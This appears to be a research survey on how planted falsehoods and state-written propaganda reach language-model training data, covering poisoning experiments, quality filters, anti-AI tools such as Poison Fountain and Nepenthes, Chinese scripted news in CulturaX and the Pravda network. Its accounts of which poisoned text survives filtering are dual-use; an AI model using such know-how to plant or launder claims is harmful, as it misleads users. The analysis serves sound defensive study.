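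This estimate assumes that the effect depends on the share of planted text. If it depends on the number of planted tokens instead, the task is far smaller. The 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points after about 520,000 planted tokens, or about 10,400 comments. Getting that many into a dataset would take around 260,000 pages with comments.

At least for base models, the paper's results fit the number of planted tokens somewhat better than their share of the training data. At a rate of 0.01%, the smallest model was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 at a tenth of that rate and shifted by 11.1. But larger models also memorise more from each example, so these results can't cleanly separate the effect of the number of planted tokens from that of model size. The training data also repeated the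 same 40 exchanges, about 260 times each for the largest model at the lowest rate, and software that deletes repeated passages would remove many of those copies. Applying either figure to a commercial model means extrapolating from 52 billion training tokens to 15 trillion, and to an assistant with much heavier post-training.

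## What quality filters measure and what they let through

The Olmo 3 filters rejected most of the pages in Graf and colleagues' simulation, but the planted comments contributed little to the rejections. Developers choose filters for how much they help a model learn from the same amount of computing, not for whether they catch planted text.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents the usual method. FineWeb is a dataset of 15 trillion tokens that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl. The team trained more than 70 small models on differently processed text and kept the processing steps that raised scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense. The tests contain no questions about Zelensky's yachts, so letting through every story about them would not have lowered a filter's score.

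### Rules, languages and duplicates

The first filters in a pipeline are rules simple enough to run on billions of pages. Google researchers built C4 from a 2019 crawl and left out every page with a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code, or "lorem ipsum", the dummy text that designers use. Later rules mostly count features such as repeated lines. A small model also estimates each page's language, and FineWeb kept a page only if its English score was at least 0.65 out of 1.

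In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl passes such filters. They applied the first three filters below separately and the last two as whole recipes.

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two very common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| Limits on repeated lines, paragraphs and phrases | 45.3% |
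| English only | 28.2% |
| All of the above and similar rules (the recipe of a dataset called RefinedWeb) | 13% |
| The RefinedWeb recipe, duplicate removal and a quality classifier (the DCLM recipe) | 2.1% |

The language filter removes more than any other rule. A false claim in Russian is very unlikely to enter an English dataset until someone translates it, even if its source looks reliable.

Removing duplicates can leave the worse text behind. The FineWeb team first tried removing duplicates across all 96 crawls it was using. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest crawls, yet the resulting models hardly improved. In one crawl from 2013, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% that was removed, and contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages tend to stay online and get crawled again, which may be why text that appeared only once was so often junk.

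FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a false page that stays online for five years can appear in it dozens of times. Dolma 3, the dataset behind Olmo 3, would start with a single copy. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which having more duplicates was a weak sign of higher quality. A paid press release on a hundred news sites would look good by that measure, but Dolma 3 discards the duplicate count.

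### Choosing examples of good text

Rules can't distinguish a useful page from a useless one with the same layout, so developers added quality classifiers, which learn from examples. The examples developers choose have changed a great deal since 2019.

OpenAI built GPT-2's training set without a classifier, by collecting the pages that upvoted Reddit posts linked to and leaving out Wikipedia. A year later it needed much more text for GPT-3, so it trained a classifier to find Common Crawl pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection, Wikipedia or books.

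To train a quality classifier for its first LLaMA model in 2023, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites as examples of good text. *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe et al., 2025) describes a similar classifier in RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate LLaMA's data. With this method, a Wikipedia editor who cites a page helps define good text for the rest of the web. One bad citation among many thousands would hardly matter, but a developer who trained a classifier on French Wikipedia's references today would teach it, in small part, to favour the machine-written news sites that volunteers are now removing.

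Newer classifiers rely less on encyclopedias and more on text that answers questions. DCLM's classifier learned from two collections of good examples, both named in the label of each page's score on the *DCLM-baseline* dataset card. One is OpenHermes, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The other is a set of popular posts from r/explainlikeimfive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Its bad examples were ordinary web pages. Dolma 3 uses both collections and adds two sets of chatbot conversations.

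To make FineWeb-Edu, a smaller version of FineWeb, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The grading focused on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical papers. Hugging Face then trained a smaller model to imitate the grades and kept pages graded 3 or more, leaving 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. The filter worked as intended, with a small model trained on FineWeb-Edu scoring 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb.

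Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM combined DCLM's classifier with one of their own. Of the 200,000 examples of good text used to train their classifier, 190,000 were textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a language model. The other 10,000 were web pages that a language model had rated highly.

Many recent filters have therefore learned what good writing is from chatbots. They may favour machine-written pages as a result, though a preference for clear explanation would look much the same. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that pages score higher after a model rewrites them in Wikipedia's style, but some of the increase may have come from the machine's prose rather than the encyclopedic style.

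Developers also reuse one another's filtered datasets. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a November report on models for phones and similar devices, describes training data that combines Dolma 3, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, with each dataset's original filtering left in place. Removing duplicates cut the combined collection by 11.6%, mostly because the three datasets had kept some of the same pages. A page that got past one of these filters in 2024 can still be in the training data of a model released two years later.

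### How a classifier scores a page

The DCLM classifier is a fastText model, a type that is quick enough to run on the whole web. During training it learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a document d, it averages the vectors of all the words and pairs in it to get h(d), and then calculates

s(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h(d)))

Here w is another learned vector, and w·h(d) means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The score s(d), between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the document came from the good examples rather than the ordinary web. The developer chooses a threshold τ in advance and keeps the document if s(d) ≥ τ.

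The two paragraphs below and their scores are invented to illustrate the formula, with τ = 0.5.

| Paragraph | w·h(d) | s(d) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At high altitude, water boils at a higher temperature because the thin air holds in the heat. Pasta therefore cooks faster in the mountains." | 2.4 | 0.92 | Kept |
| "pasta take ages up mountain lol, water boil at less hot there bc air thin" | −3.0 | 0.05 | Dropped |

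The first paragraph reads well but is wrong, while the second is accurate despite its clumsy prose. Correcting the first would barely change its score, because this type of classifier averages vectors for all the words and adjacent word pairs in a text. A 300-word article has 599 vectors (300 words and 299 pairs), and correcting one word in the middle, such as a wrong year, changes only three of them.

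The FineWeb-Edu classifier uses a larger language model to represent the page, so it can take context into account better. But it was trained to predict Llama's grades for educational value, and a clear lesson with one false date may well deserve a high grade on that measure.

### Extra copies of favoured text

Developers also decide how many times each page that passes the filter appears in the training data. The Olmo team sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 levels of quality, then included more copies of pages from the higher levels, up to seven of each. In its example, the team drops the worst 40% of pages and includes the best 5% seven times. A planted page in that top 5% would count as much as seven pages that appear once.

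Choosing a source by name doesn't guarantee it extra weight. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up only 0.067% of the documents the team collected, and the pretraining mix used about 2.5 billion of their 3.7 billion tokens. By contrast, the mix repeated a collection of mathematical web pages, expanding it from 34 billion tokens to 152 billion, or more than four copies on average.

Material derived from Wikipedia makes up a larger share of the 100-billion-token stage that follows. Of these tokens, 3 billion are reading-comprehension questions and answers that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages, which is more than all the Wikipedia text in pretraining. Another 5.9 billion are multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from posts and comments in academic subreddits. A claim in a Reddit comment can thus become the answer marked correct in a multiple-choice question, and the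 question may not show where the answer came from.

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 billion machine-written tokens based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A model wrote about a hundred different questions for each passage used, and other steps turned these into training examples with answers. A wrong date in a passage could reappear in a hundred different wordings, and software that looks for copied text would probably miss the repetition. Most of the articles cover subjects that Wikipedia's editors list as vital, so errors are less likely to last in them than in articles on minor subjects.

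The SYNTH models did well on factual precision, as measured by FActScore. But FActScore normally checks statements against Wikipedia, so an error the models learned from Wikipedia would count as correct.

### Deliberately false text

Some opponents of AI now serve false or meaningless text to crawlers, so researchers can test filters on text that people have used against AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines three tools that produce such text. Poison Fountain is an online service that writes text and code with deliberate errors, for websites to pass on to crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which generate endless linked pages of meaningless text to waste a crawler's time.

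Poison Fountain's output reads normally. One of its news items describes a baseball game played by the Fort Worth Astros, though the Astros are from Houston. Zhang and colleagues checked 322 of its documents by hand and found at least one error in 68% of them, so nearly a third may be harmless. They then ran text from all three tools through their own reconstructions of three public pipelines.

| Text | Survived FineWeb | Survived C4 | Survived DCLM |
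|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes (generated from web text) | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The DCLM pipeline rejected nearly everything, whether false or not. It kept one of the 968 false documents (0.1%) and only 0.2% of ordinary web pages. When Zhang and colleagues ran DCLM's quality classifier on its own, 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text scored above the threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. Most of the false text that the pipelines removed failed a formatting rule. That rule removed real technical documentation, which Poison Fountain mostly imitates, even more often.

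Only 28.1% of the unfiltered pages were in English, and the pipelines reject the rest, so it is misleading to compare FineWeb's survival rates of 13.0% for false text and 8.7% for ordinary pages. If all the surviving ordinary pages were English, about 31% of the ordinary English pages survived FineWeb and 54% survived C4. FineWeb's filters therefore removed proportionally more of the false text than of ordinary English pages, and C4's removed about the same proportion of each. The errors in the false text did not affect either result.

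Code was even harder to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues used the filters from StarCoder2, an open project that trains models on public code. The filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub, the main site for sharing programs. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code the researchers checked was faulty, both before and after filtering. The filters check whether code is well formed, and a program can be well formed but do the opposite of what it should. The test assumes that someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to GitHub, because StarCoder2 takes its code from there and not from web pages.

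Zhang and colleagues also searched Common Crawl's releases from January to June 2026 for the tools' output. They found 564 distinct documents from three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Nepenthes accounted for 495 and Poison Fountain for 14. The tools' own developers ran all three sites. The one independent Poison Fountain site they checked wasn't in the archive, so the study doesn't show that the service is reaching Common Crawl through its supporters' websites.

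Even fewer pages got into FineWeb. Of the three sites, only the Nepenthes one was archived early enough to be in the released dataset. Zhang and colleagues found one Nepenthes page among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two crawls. It contains phrases such as "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English. Common Crawl had archived 36 Nepenthes pages in those two crawls, and the researchers' reconstructed pipeline predicted that about one of them would get through.

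That page is a documented case of an anti-AI tool's output reaching a released training dataset. But the page is nonsense that makes no claim, and one page among hundreds of millions is very unlikely to affect a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train any models on the tools' output.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Ordinary machine-written text is far more common than deliberately poisoned text. The estimate that about 24% of pages contain AI text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, an October 2026 study that sampled more than five million pages from Common Crawl releases between 2019 and 2026. The study corrects its estimates for AI detectors' mistakes, partly by measuring how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone published text from language models.

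| Pages in August 2026 | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| .com addresses | 29.5% |
| .org addresses | 14.6% |
| .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| Best-connected domains | 11.6% |
| Least-connected domains | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |

Differences in language, page length and links explain only a small part of the gap between .com and .gov. The overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since then. Nearly 80% of the increase since 2021 came from the less connected 99% of domains, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

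Going by these growth rates, about 11% of pages contained AI text in January 2025, just after the last crawl used for Dolma 3. A developer who builds an English dataset from this year's crawls starts with text that is about one third AI-written or AI-edited, though that portion is not necessarily false.

The estimates describe pages before most quality filtering, so the share of machine-written pages in a finished dataset could be higher or lower. Classifiers trained on chatbot answers may score machine-written pages higher, while rules against repetition and duplicates may remove many of those made with the least effort.

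### The case for filtering less

Strict filters also leave developers short of text. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), at Nvidia, point out that the filters for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu remove about 90% of the data, which leaves too little for a training run as long as Llama 3.1's, which used 15 trillion tokens. They relied less on rules, combined several classifiers, and had a model rephrase some of the text. Emami Gohari and colleagues likewise designed their filters to keep about 10 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

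Mohri and colleagues ask whether a developer with enough computing power should filter at all. They define the value of a dataset D as the lowest error that any amount of training on it can achieve:

L*(D) = min over M and N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

A(D, M, N) is the model produced by training M parameters on dataset D for N steps, and ℓ is its error when predicting text it was not trained on. The definition does not account for training time, so a dataset that takes a hundred times longer to learn from can still rank higher.

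Researchers took random samples of Common Crawl, starting at 670 million tokens, and trained models on each sample and on filtered versions of it. With little compute, training on the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But with long enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, results from the unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with those from most of the filtered versions.

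Mohri and colleagues added documents of random letters to the smallest sample, and separately added real documents with the words in random order. Surprisingly, neither did much harm to the larger models, and the scrambled documents even helped, presumably because words that belong together still appeared in the same document. A large enough model may learn to keep such text separate from normal prose.

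None of this is a reason to drop filters now. Extrapolating from their small samples, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their entire 240-trillion-token archive would beat the RefinedWeb filtering recipe at about 10^30 calculations. They put the largest current training runs at around 5 × 10^26, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 for 2030. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing is limited.

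A model can distinguish scrambled words from anything a user would want, but a fluent article containing a planted falsehood looks just like the text the model is supposed to imitate. Mohri and colleagues accept this, and expect a model trained on enough repetitions of the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France to learn the claim as true. They argue that such text is rare. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions and used GPT-5 mini to classify whether each page supported the correct answer. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages per question that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it.

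However, exam questions are a favourable test because many people have written accurately about their subjects. In April 2024, by contrast, the only pages about bixonimania were false. The archive that Mohri and colleagues used also ends before 2023, so it contains little machine-written text. They say it is unclear whether more machine-written text would do harm.

Less filtering would also admit more planted text. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, about 5.5% of the planted comments that survived text extraction also passed the filters, so without filters about 18 times as many would have entered the dataset. Much more ordinary text would enter too, so the planted comments' share of the dataset would rise by far less. The risk of not filtering therefore depends on whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training data affects a model.

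## State-written news in Chinese-language training data

A planted comment makes up very little of any dataset, but a government that writes for dozens of newspapers produces far more text than any commenter could. *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature by Waight, Yang and colleagues in May 2026, is the most complete attempt so far to follow such text from its publisher to a model's answers. In six linked studies, mostly about China, the researchers looked for state-written news in an open training dataset, tested whether commercial models had memorised it, trained a model on it, and compared models' answers in different languages. They could not inspect the data behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the link from the dataset to those products is an inference.

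### From a directive to a newspaper

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party, or another central body, sometimes scripts a news article and directs newspapers to print it. Both party and commercial newspapers print these scripts. In a sample of 46 newspapers, some scripts appeared in at least 30 on the same day. A reader may see from the first line that a story came from Xinhua, the state news agency, but not that the newspaper had to run it.

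Some of the same researchers had earlier classified 530,694 articles as scripted, out of about ten million that Chinese newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. These classifications are predictions, so some will be wrong. For the Nature paper, they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call the combined collection "state-coordinated media".

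### Matching five words at a time

The dataset they searched was CulturaX, which holds 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages and derives from Common Crawl. Its Chinese part has 189.5 million documents. Software split each document into words, listed every sequence of five neighbouring words, and compared the list with those of the state-coordinated articles. The measure was cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

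Here a and b are vectors that count how often each five-word sequence occurs in the two documents, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the score is the number of shared sequences divided by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sequences in each document. For example, if a web page with 2,000 sequences contains the whole of a 500-sequence article, the score is 500/√(2,000 × 500), or 0.5.

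Waight and colleagues counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. In the invented example, 200 shared sequences would be enough. The threshold is low because a crawled page also contains menus, advertisements and other stories. They chose the figure after two research assistants read a sample of pairs with different scores. Among pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 85.6% involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

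About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among pages with political keywords, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98% and was highest for pages about plenary meetings of the party's Central Committee. For pages that mentioned football or the weather, the share was close to the average.

These are shares of documents, not tokens. Most matched pages shared only a passage with a state article, so the share of text is probably lower. The paper also reports that matches outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but the researchers counted matches by copied text and Wikipedia pages by web address, which misses copies of Wikipedia on other sites. When they searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12 to 1, which is still very large.

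### Why 12% is the figure to remember

Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a known government address or one of 3,383 Chinese news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included the central government's website, Xinhua's and a party-owned news site in Beijing, but also the sites of a biotechnology company and a machinery manufacturer, and a site for reading novels. The machinery manufacturer's site had 1,571 matched pages, the same number as the site of the People's Daily, the party's main newspaper.

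This is the closest available measurement of laundering in training data. Most of the matched pages did not come from recognisable state media, so a filter that checks web addresses would not link them to the state. Blocking every government and news site on the researchers' list would remove about one in eight matched pages, compared with one in thirteen Chinese pages overall (7.64%). The headline of Hendrix (2026), *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, leaves out this difficulty, which is the most awkward one for developers.

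The 12.2% figure is too low because the researchers' list will have missed some government and news sites. The figure also excludes documents without a usable web address. According to *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, the domain analysis covers 141.1 million of the 189.5 million documents. A document's origin may also be clear from its text but not its address, as when a company reposts a story that still begins "Xinhua, Beijing".

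Waight and colleagues think that scripted articles themselves make up the smaller part of the matched pages. More of the matches, they think, probably come from standard official wording that people repeat across the Chinese internet without being told to. For example, a factory's web page about its study of Xi Jinping Thought might match a script because both use the same stock sentences. Such a page still puts the state's wording into the dataset under the factory's name, even though it doesn't reprint the news.

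### Phrases that commercial models complete

The researchers tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorised phrases to find out whether they had trained on similar text. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of the other pages. They then gave each model the first ten words of every phrase. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the phrases typical of other pages.

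The researchers used a loose definition of "completed". They counted the characters they would have to change to turn the model's ending into the real one, divided by the length of the longer ending, and accepted any result below 0.4. For example, one phrase describes countries that want to speed up their development while keeping their independence. A model wrote that they wanted to develop while keeping their distinctive culture, and this counted as memorised, with a score of 0.37. With a limit of 0.2, the rates fell by about half.

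A more serious objection is that official Chinese is so formulaic that a model could finish the phrases without having seen them. The researchers tested this by measuring how many different endings each opening has on the web, using Shannon entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(xᵢ) log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the share of occurrences of the opening X that continue with the ending xᵢ. If every occurrence ends the same way, H is zero. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, many of which were copyright notices and disclaimers. So the state phrases were actually harder to guess.

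The paper suggests that models memorise them because the state repeats them so often, but its own counts don't fit this explanation well. In a 5% sample of CulturaX, the typical state opening appeared 89 times and the typical ordinary one 3,469 times. Commercial datasets may have a different balance, but nobody outside the companies can check.

The researchers also tried longer passages, taking three sentences from each of 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on one day. Across all five models, they got 50 near-copies of 37 passages. In one of the convincing cases, three models were given the opening of a 2015 report on an interest rate cut and supplied both new rates, 5.1% and 2.25%, in nearly the same words as the original. The weak cases include four, among them Claude Sonnet's only success, in which the opening already contained a photo caption that the article went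 on to repeat, so the model only had to copy its prompt.

Taken together, the tests make it very likely that the commercial models trained on some of this text, whichever websites it came from.

### Training a model on the scripts

The next experiment tested whether such text changes a model's answers. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with very little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on Chinese text. They gave every version, including the original without the added pretraining, the same short post-training on English instructions, then asked 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the original model's answer.

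Any Chinese text might make a model more favorable to China, so the researchers trained separate copies on three collections of similar-length documents. The table also shows each copy's answer to one question after training on 64,000 examples.

| Text added | What it tests | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Starting point | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
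| Random Chinese web pages that share little wording with state media | Effect of more Chinese text | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, with similar topics and years | Effect of Chinese news | No, the political system is "a hybrid" |
| Scripted articles | Effect of the script itself | No, "China is a democratic country" |

All three collections made the answers more favourable to China, and the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted examples, the new model gave the answer that GPT-4o judged more favourable to China almost 80% of the time. Two identical models would score 50%. The comparison with unscripted news is the most useful because those newspapers were also under state control and covered broadly the same subjects. Without it, the result would show little more than that a model's answers reflect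 the outlook of its training text.

The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change of tone on most questions could produce it. Individual answers also don't always follow the pattern. When asked about local elections, the copy trained on random web pages called them fair and described a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted news mentioned unfair rules.

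Continued pretraining also differs from training a model from scratch in ways that probably exaggerate the effect:

- The scripts came last. Models tend to retain more of what they saw recently, and in ordinary pretraining the scripts would be scattered among trillions of other tokens. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, an account for general readers, the researchers themselves urge caution for this reason.
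- The added text was all of one kind. Each example was at most 512 tokens long, so 6,400 of them come to no more than 3.3 million tokens, but no other new text competed with them.
- The post-training was light, at 6,706 examples, and almost entirely in English. When the researchers translated those examples into Chinese, the effect of the scripts shrank.

The experiment also used LoRA, a method that uses less compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. It is hard to know in which direction this shifts the result. Repeating the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B gave broadly similar results.

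Graf and colleagues did mix their planted text into pretraining from the start, but in much smaller models. Neither experiment shows how much state-written news changes a commercial assistant.

### The same question in two languages

The scripted articles affected answers in Chinese most. The effect was smaller in Japanese and Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and smaller still in most other languages tested. If commercial models were trained on the same kind of text, their answers should also be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

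GPT-3.5 answered questions about China more favourably when they were asked in Chinese. Nine research assistants compared pairs of its answers, translated into one language so that they couldn't tell which question had been in Chinese. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give. The researchers had registered this test in advance.

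With a language model as the judge and a larger set of questions, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models' answers were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern.

The result held for questions that real people had asked about Xi or the party, 822 from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The researchers estimate that only 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in the ChatGPT collection began with Chinese politics, and in about half of those the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay.

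The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government and institutions, compared with their answers in English. For countries with a very free press, the answers differed little or were slightly harsher in the local language. The pattern was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, perhaps because the models, especially Claude, avoided judging them.

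The project's website gives results from the same tests on newer models that were current in spring 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing, who co-wrote the paper, reports that all of them were still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

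Messing also reports that the newer models complete far more of the state phrases. Larger models do memorise more, but the results aren't directly comparable because the newer models received different instructions and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, according to *Memorization Evidence*, the relevant page of the website. The cross-country test changed too. *Cross-National Audit* leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, which the paper had kept in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, refused 33.6% of the questions, while GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5%.

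DeepSeek's model also shows a weakness in comparing a model's answers in Chinese with its answers in English. *Cross-Model Audit* points out that the model is so favourable to China in both languages that the gap between them is small. When the researchers compared models with one another instead, DeepSeek's was the most favourable to China in both languages. A developer could also close the gap by internally translating every question into English, without removing any state-written text from the training data.

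### Other explanations

The comparisons between languages are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that each of its studies has other possible explanations. For example, Chinese speakers may write more warmly about China than English speakers do. The training experiment gives this some support, since even the random web pages made Llama's answers more favourable. But people wrote those pages under censorship, so the pages would contain less criticism even if none of them repeated a script. Censorship is also state control of the media, but it removes text before it can reach the training data, so filtering that data cannot correct for it.

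Post-training is another possible explanation. Developers may do less of it in Chinese, or a model may treat a question in Chinese as a clue to what the user wants to hear. Neither idea easily explains why the models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably, whose governments Chinese state media tend to defend.

The 37-country result is the easiest to explain in other ways. The six countries with the freest press are all Nordic or Baltic, and the six with the least free include Tajikistan and Turkmenistan, whose languages have little text online. Wealth, region and the amount of available text all vary with press freedom, and 37 countries are too few to separate their effects. However, when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, the pattern mostly disappeared, so the result isn't just due to answers being politer in some languages.

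State-written claims can also reach chatbot users through live search. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard with ten false pro-China claims. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to differences in the sources and systems the chatbots rely on. A chatbot that searches the Chinese web to answer Chinese questions could show this gap even if its training data played no part.

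State influence on the text still seems the best single explanation for Waight and colleagues' results, because it predicts the direction of nearly all of them. No one yet knows how much of the gap in commercial models comes from scripted news rather than from censorship or ordinary patriotism.

There is little published criticism of the paper so far. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, objects that the same reasoning applies to American national myths in English-language sources. This largely fits the paper's argument that any sufficiently large institution can have this effect. But the paper's main tests use English as the baseline, so they are poorly suited to finding a slant in English.

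### Influence without intent

State-scripted news can influence language models even if nobody in Beijing had them in mind. The scripted articles were written for Chinese newspaper readers between 2012 and 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Waight and colleagues compare the mechanism to data poisoning but believe the influence so far has been unintentional, which would put it outside the strict meaning of poisoning.

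They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, words it consistently, and writes in a language that few people use elsewhere and that is scarce in training data. State media often have the further advantage of being free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

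A smaller study of vaccination schedules suggests that the institution needn't have a political motive either. The researchers asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive particular vaccines. The models usually gave the American schedule. Where a country's schedule differed, though, they were more likely to give the local one if most speakers of the language lived in that country. The health ministries presumably just wanted children to be vaccinated on time.

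The paper may itself change governments' incentives by showing that text written for newspaper readers can also reach chatbots' users. The Pravda network has hardly any human readers, which suggests that some propagandists had already worked this out.

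## The Pravda network, from mass publishing to chatbot answers

The Pravda network's articles have appeared in Wikipedia's footnotes, Common Crawl and chatbots' search results. No study has yet shown that a model learned anything from the articles in training.

### Who runs it and what it copies

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign influence operations online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries*, Viginum identified the administrator as TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. TigerWeb's owner, Yevhen Shevchenko, had worked for a company behind websites of the Russian-backed Crimean government. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported that Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation and the research firm Molfar Intelligence said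 in August 2026 that they had confirmed the technical link. That link doesn't show who pays for the network or sets its aims.

The sites carry very little original writing. *Link by link* (2025), a study by the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), found that they mostly republish posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media. The sites rely heavily on machine translation. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) counted 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions.

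Estimates of how much the network publishes conflict. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cites a figure from the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, of more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or one every nine seconds. ISD counted 5.8 million articles between 2014 and late 2025. If both figures were right, the network would have published only 2.2 million articles in all the other years, including most of 2025, when ISD says a new one was still appearing every few seconds. The two groups probably counted different sets of sites.

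### Is it writing for machines?

DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape the answers of language models. The network publishes millions of articles for very few readers, which needs some explanation, and programs can easily collect its sites. DFRLab says the main English site gives crawlers a sitemap, a list of its pages, so they don't have to follow links to find them. Euromaidan Press quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Russia, who told officials in Moscow that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

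This evidence is circumstantial. The network started eight years before ChatGPT, and ordinary websites publish sitemaps to help search engines. No published evidence links Dougan to TigerWeb, so the remark shows only that someone had suggested the idea to Russian officials.

Another possible motive is to replace websites blocked by sanctions. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), a Latvian test of chatbots, notes that the network became noticeable when the EU sanctioned Russian state media. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that it still republishes those outlets' material inside the EU. But the network fails as a replacement because hardly anyone visits it, and its owners have kept expanding it anyway. AI models are therefore a likely target, probably along with search engines, but "almost certainly" is too strong without internal documents.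 The leaked plans in which the Social Design Agency boasts of "training" AI platforms come from a different contractor.

### Links from Wikipedia and the press

In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, a joint investigation with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 of these links and the Ukrainian edition had 580, together nearly four fifths of the total. The English edition had 133. Most of the links led to crimea-news.com, the network's oldest site.

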